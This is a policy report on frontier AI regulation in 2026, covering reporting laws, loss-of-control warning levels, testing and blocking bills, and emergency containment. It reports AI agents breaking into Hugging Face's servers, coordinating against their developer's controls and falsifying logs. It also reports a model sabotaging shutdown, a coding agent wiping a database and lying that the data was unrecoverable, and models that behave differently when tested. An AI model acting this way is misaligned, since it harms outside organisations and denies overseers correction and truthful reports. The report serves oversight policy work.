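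SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model they release. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

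The law is weaker on internal deployment. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" it chooses. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "internal use".

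New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes despite President Trump's opposition to state regulation of AI.

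The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can choose to show compliance by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Loss of control is one of four risks that the code's signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and, before releasing each model, a report on it. They must report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days if it involves a death and 15 days if it causes other serious harm. The Act applies mainly to models on the European market, so it is debatable whether it covers models that a company only uses internally.

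| Law or code | Start | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Published frameworks, as in California; independent audits every year from 2028 |
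| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, and the European maximum is at least 15 times as high. For the largest developers, $1 million is a far smaller share of revenue.

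How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. It is doubtful, for example, that California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their limits. The law requires reports only of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack injured nobody. Other harm qualifies if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified logs in a test of hacking rather than deception, so California could argue that this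 clause applied. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company.

The European five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits the facts better, but OpenAI could dispute whether it applied, since the company never planned to release the model behind most of the attacking agents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and states disagree over such questions of definition and scope, and warns that such details have often blocked legislation.

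Outsiders can't easily judge how well SB 53 works, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement the law, argues that early decisions will shape it for years, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming reports. It also says that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A good start would be to require companies to report when an AI system breaks into outside computers, even if nobody is hurt.

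State laws can have effects beyond state borders. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. States could also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential reports through a platform that state financial regulators already use.

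Federal law could change these state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states will accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards for some duties. A draft federal bill goes further and would override for three years state laws on AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

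California also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices agents with access they shouldn't have may not be protected, though they could easily be the first person to see a problem. In the European Union, general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act.

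### Indicators and warning levels

Officials who receive reports still have to decide which of them are warnings. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The three work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, from an indication, which is a documented case of that behaviour. They propose seven indicators:

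- Scheming: covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's while appearing to comply.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or data beyond the limits that people set.
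- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that produced the right results in training but the wrong ones elsewhere.
- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing safe behaviour through updates and use.

Some of the warning signs are striking. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. A weaker sign is insecure code, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues class as goal misgeneralisation. They cite a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found security flaws in about 12% of the code. Human programmers write insecure code too, and a warning sign this broad would be present almost all the time.

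The same report sorts the evidence into levels, which work somewhat like official terrorism alerts:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several incidents in real use; two or more indicators together; indications growing more frequent or sophisticated |
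| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems actively undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

The Hugging Face attack could fall at almost any of the middle levels. It began in a controlled evaluation, which points to level 1, but a "low" rating would be clearly wrong because the agents broke into a real company's servers. The attack also showed at least three indicators: the agents gained unauthorised access, coordinated with one another to get round OpenAI's controls, and in some cases falsified logs. The harm was measurable but small. On those criteria, the attack belongs at level 4.

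However, incidents of this kind were not widespread in real use, and the scale doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all of its criteria or just some. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the coding agent that wiped a company's database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They find deception, self-preservation and scheming in its behaviour. If meeting any one criterion is enough, this would be a "severe" case, even though it ranks as only a deviation on Apollo's scale of damage.

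In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma offers a simpler test for distinguishing level 3 from level 4, which is whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the attack was at level 3, because Hugging Face cut off the intruders. This is open to dispute, since OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem had failed, but level 3 still seems the best reading because the later intervention worked.

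A deeper ambiguity is that some of the scale's criteria describe a single event, such as three indicators in one case, while others describe the state of the world, such as widespread incidents. A government could reasonably rate the Hugging Face attack at level 3 and the overall situation at level 2 or 3, depending on whether it counts Anthropic's four cases as part of the same pattern. The IST researchers declined to say what the current level was in February. They also left concrete responses to later publications, so declaring level 3 doesn't yet commit anyone to any action. Before adopting the scale, a government would have to decide who sets the level and what follows from each one. It should not reserve its main response for level 4, because the researchers warn that dangerous systems may already be in use at scale by then.

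### Does disclosure change behaviour?

The modest case for disclosure is that it supplies evidence for later policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents California's choice as a way to build the information that future rules will need. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

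A more ambitious claim is that disclosure makes companies safer. In California, a developer that has published a framework violates the law if it breaks the framework or makes a materially false statement about it. Companies also learn from one another. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look for cases of its own. This is good evidence that disclosure can change what a rival does, but weaker evidence for the laws, because both companies disclosed voluntarily and an outside victim had already noticed the attack in OpenAI's case. Stronger evidence would be incidents that companies reported because of a law and that nobody outside the company would otherwise have discovered.

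Critics reply that the companies are judging themselves. A developer writes its own framework, assesses its own models and initially decides whether an event is reportable. It can also change the framework, and Casper and Mindermann note that some companies recently revised theirs after crossing earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. California requires a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which lets the public see when a company weakens its framework but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

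Audits and whistleblowers partly address this objection. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will check whether developers follow their own policies, making it harder for a company to claim safeguards it doesn't use. But a company could pass by following a weak policy, because no American law yet requires the policy to be adequate.

Honest reports can also be wrong. Anthropic, for example, changed its mind about the cause of its incidents. California allows developers to correct a report when they learn more but does not require them to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require companies to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. Both gaps mattered after the Hugging Face attack, because logs had been falsified and OpenAI limited the outside investigation. A duty to preserve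 original logs and admit independent investigators after a serious incident would fix much of this, with little burden on companies that have no incidents.

The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, has the opposite complaint. It includes New York's Act in its "AI Terrible Ten" and warns of excessive paperwork and unclear reporting duties. The complaint about unclear duties is fair, since it is hard to tell whether SB 53 covered the July attack. The paperwork seems a lesser problem, because the heaviest duties apply only to very large developers, and California lets them meet its publication rules with the model documentation that many already produce.

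The hardest objection to answer is that reports don't prevent incidents. If the clock had started with the warning sign at OpenAI on 4 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen six days after Hugging Face cut off the intruders, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the day OpenAI approved the restart of its tests. But neither law would have applied to the warning sign, because an internal outage with no injuries is not a critical safety incident. A duty to report near misses, like the one CSET recommends, could have covered it.

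Supporters can fairly answer that reports are meant to prevent the next incident rather than stop the current one. A regulator who hears of a faulty test at one company can warn the others, and several developers were running similar tests. That argument works when incidents are small and companies have time to learn from them, but it is much weaker if the first serious loss of control is irreversible. Even a perfect report on 4 July would have gone to an office that can review it and pass it on but has no power under SB 53 to halt a test.

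## Testing before release and the power to block a model

To stop a dangerous model, a government needs evidence that it is dangerous and legal authority to act on that evidence. In 2026 the US government has mostly tried to gather the evidence, with the companies' consent. Several bills would make testing compulsory, and Senate negotiators are drafting one that would let the government keep a model off the market. People often call all of this "testing", but the word covers four different arrangements:

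- Voluntary testing: a developer lets officials examine a model before release, and can refuse.
- Mandatory testing: a developer has to submit the model, but can release it whatever the result unless the law sets a pass mark.
- Continuous access: outside experts follow a model through training and internal use.
- Blocking power: an official or a judge can forbid a release, a training run or the internal use of a model.

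A government can have the power to block a model without requiring tests, or the reverse. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline with an export-control letter, although no federal law required anyone to test them. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require every large developer to take part in government tests, but the tests would not be pass-or-fail.

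### Voluntary access under the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. The signed order asks developers for 30 days of access to a model before its public release. An earlier version asked for 90 days, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports.

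Even the weaker order was a change for an administration that had promised to dismantle regulatory barriers. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change to evidence of models bypassing their guardrails, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, and the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical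 infrastructure. Some accounts wrongly count the 30 days back from the public launch. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance.

Hacking skill matters for loss of control because a model that can break into servers has more places to escape to. But the order does not call for testing whether a model tends to exceed its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had both the hacking skill and the tendency to exceed their instructions.

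*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that voluntary schemes with many members tend to become a standard that everyone has to meet. A developer may also not know in advance whether its model will be covered, because the criteria are classified.

The framework that sets out how developers take part is not classified, but the White House has kept it private. Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished it but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune the next day that only selected companies would know the details.

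Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites people close to the talks and reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. One source told her that the framework defines neither condition clearly. Officials want to review versions as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own staff may have only limited access to it. Such limits would be a rare restraint on internal use, but they would come late, because the company may already have been using the model internally for some time.

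The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese releases that worry US officials most. The exemption might also displease American developers of open models, some of whom fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the accord means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the old term with the new one.

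The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
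4. A committee of independent board members oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from everyone involved.

On paper, the accord reaches further than the June order because it covers training and considers alignment as well as hacking skill. It could have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. But a company that ignores the accord faces no sanction. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

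The accord may still be useful to legislators. Congress could adopt the four layers with few changes, require companies to send the outside auditor's findings to the government, and penalize companies that have no auditor. The six companies would find it awkward to object, because the accord's signatories accepted in writing that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

### Evaluators inside the company

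An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works at an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They could use the internal models, read the agents' logs, see test results before anyone edits them for publication, and question the engineers. The main advantage is seeing models do real work over months, which is hard to reproduce in a short test.

With deep access, METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Officials who examined a launch-ready model for 30 days would have had little chance of finding this, because it depends on what agents can reach inside a particular company. METR and Redwood researchers explained the agents' motive through an inquiry at OpenAI, but they began it only after the July attack.

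An evaluator already working at OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs of early July and questioned the plan to restart the tests, but the company could have overruled an evaluator who only had the right to advise it. An evaluator with the right to warn the government at once could have brought in an official, who would then have needed legal authority to order a delay.

Current proposals offer less than this. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine a developer and its models, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The developer could pay the evaluators as long as they stayed independent. The accord's outside auditor would also assess the company's controls, but would not necessarily work there day to day.

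Embedded evaluators would see trade secrets, and some might go easy on a company they hoped to join. Confidentiality rules, regular rotation and a ban of some years on joining the company would reduce both risks. A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. The US Tech Force, which the government launched in December to recruit cyber talent, had hired just ten people by late May, according to Defense One.

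### How the bills compare

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who refused to take part, or released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would use methods at least as aggressive as those they expect from real attackers, then give the developer a formal report.

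The bill sets no passing score, so a developer could release a system immediately after receiving an alarming report on it. The bill would mainly produce evidence for Congress. The department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. It would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation.

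The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that takes steps to start a large training run, so the department could probably demand and study the weights of a research model like the one behind the July attack. But the bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the department could not stop the company from running such a model internally.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would rely on private auditors. The government would license "independent verification organizations" to check whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. CAISI would get $100 million a year to set standards and oversee the auditors. But no agency could veto a model, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

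The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On a simple expected-value reading, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with an almost 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A law that aims to prevent loss of control needs an upper limit on catastrophic risk, however large the benefits.

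In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. Its duties depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not fix detailed technical standards in law. One supporter, in statements published by Capitol Releases, praises its "meaningful emergency response authority", which suggests a stronger role for the government than in the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

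Senator Mark Warner's bill, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market, or pay at least $100,000 for each day it stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A later Warner bill would require 45 days. His July bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a dangerous model that needed little compute, but developers would find it harder to tell whether the law applied to them.

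The strongest proposal is a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating, whose text has not been published. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes these terms, citing a Reuters report. The negotiators still disagree about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have. Cruz has spoken publicly of biological and nuclear threats, and a bill limited to those would do little about loss of control.

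| Proposal | Who tests | When | Standard | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal officials, with the NSA deciding coverage | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Classified hacking benchmark decides coverage | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Before release | No pass mark | Bars release by developers that refuse to take part |
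| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private auditors | After training | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million a day; no agency veto |
| Warner's S. 5061 | NSA | At least 21 days before release | Registration and access | Fines of at least $100,000 a day |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Before release | Duty of care | Government can block release; developer can go to court |
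| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Periodically | Potential for harm above a fixed threshold | Federal judge can block release |

None of the powers in the table would let the government stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model. Tests before release are most useful against dangers that begin with release, such as outsiders using a model to hack, but the July attack began inside OpenAI.

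Britain has not yet legislated. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute now depends on developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models, and a bill could give it a legal right to do so.

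### The threshold for blocking

Under Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained, the government could block a release only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington.

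The draft would also prevent any other department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an interest in that clause because the Pentagon has declared the company a supply-chain risk and the Commerce Department sent it the June letter. But a company without that history could also reasonably want a single authority and procedure.

TechSpot mocks the figures because a model that threatened $999 million in damage and 49 lives would pass, but any numerical limit has that problem. California's SB 53 and the House draft already define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, though they use the definition mainly to set out what companies must assess and report. The figures matter much more when they determine whether a company may sell its product.

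A bigger weakness is that the figures describe how bad the harm would be, but not how likely it is. Almost any capable model could contribute to a billion dollars of damage through some chain of events. The House draft's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" is better, but a court would still have to decide whether a chance of one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, is material.

No AI system has yet escaped control and caused harm on this scale, so nobody can estimate the probability by counting past cases. A judge would have to estimate it from smaller incidents and from the model's abilities and behaviour in tests. The July attack shows how difficult that would be. A rule based on actual damage would not have applied, because the damage was minimal. Under a rule based on potential damage, the government could have argued that hundreds of agents had knowingly joined an attack on a real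 company. OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face had contained the breach and that better isolation would prevent another.

Regulators can act against harms that have never happened. They judge nuclear reactor designs against accidents that no plant has suffered, by working out how each safeguard could fail. But engineers understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands the behaviour of a frontier model. With so much uncertainty, whether a model can be sold may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove safety will keep models that nobody understands off the market, along with some harmless ones, while requiring the government to prove danger will usually let them go on sale.

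A law could avoid part of this dispute by basing short holds on a model's conduct. Officials could order a hold when a model attacks a real outside target, disables monitoring or falsifies its logs, and a judge could apply the $1 billion test before any longer block. Short holds might still be frequent. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, Nolan reports, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintain real projects. The institute had switched off key safeguards for the tests, so a fair rule would lift the hold once the developer showed that the safeguards prevent such behaviour.

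### What a test can miss

All these rules depend on tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise one, as Apollo Research found with Claude 4.6. This is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a well-defended server has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognises the test, although a model that fails may have held back. Tests of what a model tends to do are much less reliable, because testers want to know how it acts when it treats the consequences as real.

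In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during what their instructions called a simulation, so a model that believes it is in a test may behave either better or worse than usual. According to Nolan, researchers still do not fully understand why the models in the British tests moved from the test environment to real targets.

Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Besides the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a safety test, after an outside testing firm misconfigured the test environment and left it with internet access. If a law orders a new government programme to attack models as hard as real adversaries would, it should also set rules for isolating the test site.

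An example with invented rates shows how these errors add up. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 frontier models are dangerous and 980 are safe. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, and the government blocks every model the test flags. Then suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, so the test catches only 80% of the other half.

| Out of 1,000 models | No model recognises the test | Half of the dangerous models recognise it |
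|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and blocked | 16 | 8 |
| Dangerous and missed | 4 | 12 |
| Safe and blocked | 49 | 49 |
| Safe and released | 931 | 931 |

Even when no model recognises the test, only 16 of the 65 blocked models, about a quarter, are dangerous. The test wrongly flags only a small share of safe models, but there are so many safe models that they make up most of those blocked. When half of the dangerous models recognise the test, only 8 of the 57 blocked models, or 14%, are dangerous, and the number of dangerous models released triples.

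If developers finished 20 frontier models a year, the government would wrongly block about one a year. It would allow the release of a dangerous one about every 12 years if no model recognised the test, and about every four years if half of the dangerous ones did.

These rates would justify a short delay more easily than a ban. If each dangerous model would otherwise cause $1 billion in damage, blocking all 65 flagged models prevents $16 billion, which is worthwhile as long as each of the 49 mistaken blocks costs less than about $327 million. A few weeks' delay might cost less than that, while a permanent ban on a leading product could cost far more. If the danger is an irreversible loss of control, the harm is much larger and a longer block is easier to defend.

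A second test would correct many mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would clear all but two or three of the 49 safe models, but also about three of the 16 dangerous ones. But the errors might not be independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. A different kind of evidence would help more, such as logs from a model's months of internal work, which an embedded evaluator could supply.

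### Objections to a blocking power

An agency that can keep an AI model off the market could use that power to reward friends and punish critics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute already complains of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In September R Street joined 27 other organisations, many of them well to its left, in a letter asking Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The letter warns that early access to models also gives the government the power to deny them to the public.

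Much of this supports legislation. The government showed in June that it can take a model offline without a blocking statute, so the lack of one offers companies little protection. A law could make the criteria public, limit how long a hold may last and require a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes. Trahan also wants to move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one. Because court approval takes time, officials would need temporary power to act while the judge considers the evidence.

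Regulatory capture, in which companies come to steer the agency that oversees them, is harder to dismiss. The letter's signatories object that a framework known only to the largest developers could entrench those developers. Private auditors who depend on a developer's fees also have a reason to be lenient, so the government could collect the fees itself and assign an auditor to each company. Publishing the rules would help smaller developers, and revenue thresholds like those in the House draft would spare them the heaviest duties. Most of the experts would still work for the companies, which is a reason to fund government testers as well.

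Developers also worry about lost time, and industry complaints of overregulation preceded the cut from 90 days to 30. A month matters when Chinese open-weight models are close behind the American ones and the framework doesn't cover them. But 30 days of access need not delay a release by 30 days, because officials could begin with an earlier version while the company finished its preparations, then check what had changed. They ask for models close to launch, which makes the test more accurate but a delay more likely. The time before release also lets trusted partners fix the flaws that a model finds before attackers have access to the model. Compulsory waiting periods between models would delay developers much longer and need a separate justification.

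Both the House and Senate drafts would also override state laws. The House version would suspend states' rules on AI development for three years but leave their laws on AI use in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Trahan's office replies that the draft makes the main protections of the California, New York and Illinois laws national, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. OpenAI wants a similar exchange, which it calls "reverse federalism", with a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

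Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the federal law adds. The Senate negotiators are at least discussing a power to block releases, which California's SB 53 lacks. Under the House draft, states would give up the right to pass stricter rules in return for audits that go somewhat further than those Illinois will require from 2028.

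## Emergency plans for an AI system that escapes control

An emergency plan covers the case where tests, audits and the power to block releases have failed to stop a dangerous model from escaping control. It sets out in advance who will detect the escape, who will decide how to respond, and what they can still switch off.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI saw an early warning sign but did not recognise how serious it was, and Hugging Face had to cut off the intruders itself.

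### Detection, escalation and containment

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, had described these weaknesses a year earlier. Their paper, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), identifies gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

Detection depends mostly on developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. Experts don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Open models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can modify them and run them without oversight.

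Escalation means passing a warning to someone who can act on it. Companies' safety frameworks handle this differently, and none gives a clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools are essential for containment but may not be enough. They may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

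| Stage | What RAND asks of governments | What RAND asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agree on a definition and criteria with developers; share information, including on where compute is | Build standard benchmarks and make them more reliable |
| Escalation | Consider mandatory reporting; open disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers; coordinate with other countries | Write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly |
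| Containment | Strengthen the security of model weights and algorithms | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible; fund research on better ones |

Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union now cover part of the middle row. There is still no threshold for a response, since even the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels don't yet trigger one.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a different trigger. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. This would catch many early warnings that cause no injury, such as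 a failure of isolation. But developers would have to write a case only before public release, so there would be no claims to weaken for a research model that a company never meant to release.

### Response and recovery

After responders stop the harm from growing, they still have to remove the threat and repair the damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats these as separate steps and sorts emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure the response disrupts.

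A Class 0 response is limited to a single data centre, and the developer can often manage it alone. Class 1 restricts shared infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down power and other critical systems over wide areas, and would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher expects few cases that involve just two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further. A government therefore can't count on the situation worsening slowly enough to give it time to prepare the next step.

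The paper also recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that work to defeat their overseers. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a market crash. The remedy is a circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that officials can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. If the breaker fails, the AI systems should be disconnected by default. Against a system that works to defeat its overseers, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation, with more senior approval at each step and no de-escalation until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

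It may be hard to tell which kind of emergency is under way. The July agents coordinated in large numbers, which looks like Gruetzemacher's accidental type, but some also falsified logs, which looks adversarial. The framework does not cover detection and verification, so a government that adopted it would need a rule for the hours before anyone knows which type it is facing. The sensible default is to use the quick cut-off first and keep the connection off until someone has checked for deception.

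An AI system may have left dormant copies that will resume if restrictions are lifted too early and the network returns. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis. Replacing the affected hardware would give nearly complete confidence that no copies remain, but few governments would pay for it. Recovery also includes keeping the government working, so the paper judges it by more than the speed of repairs.

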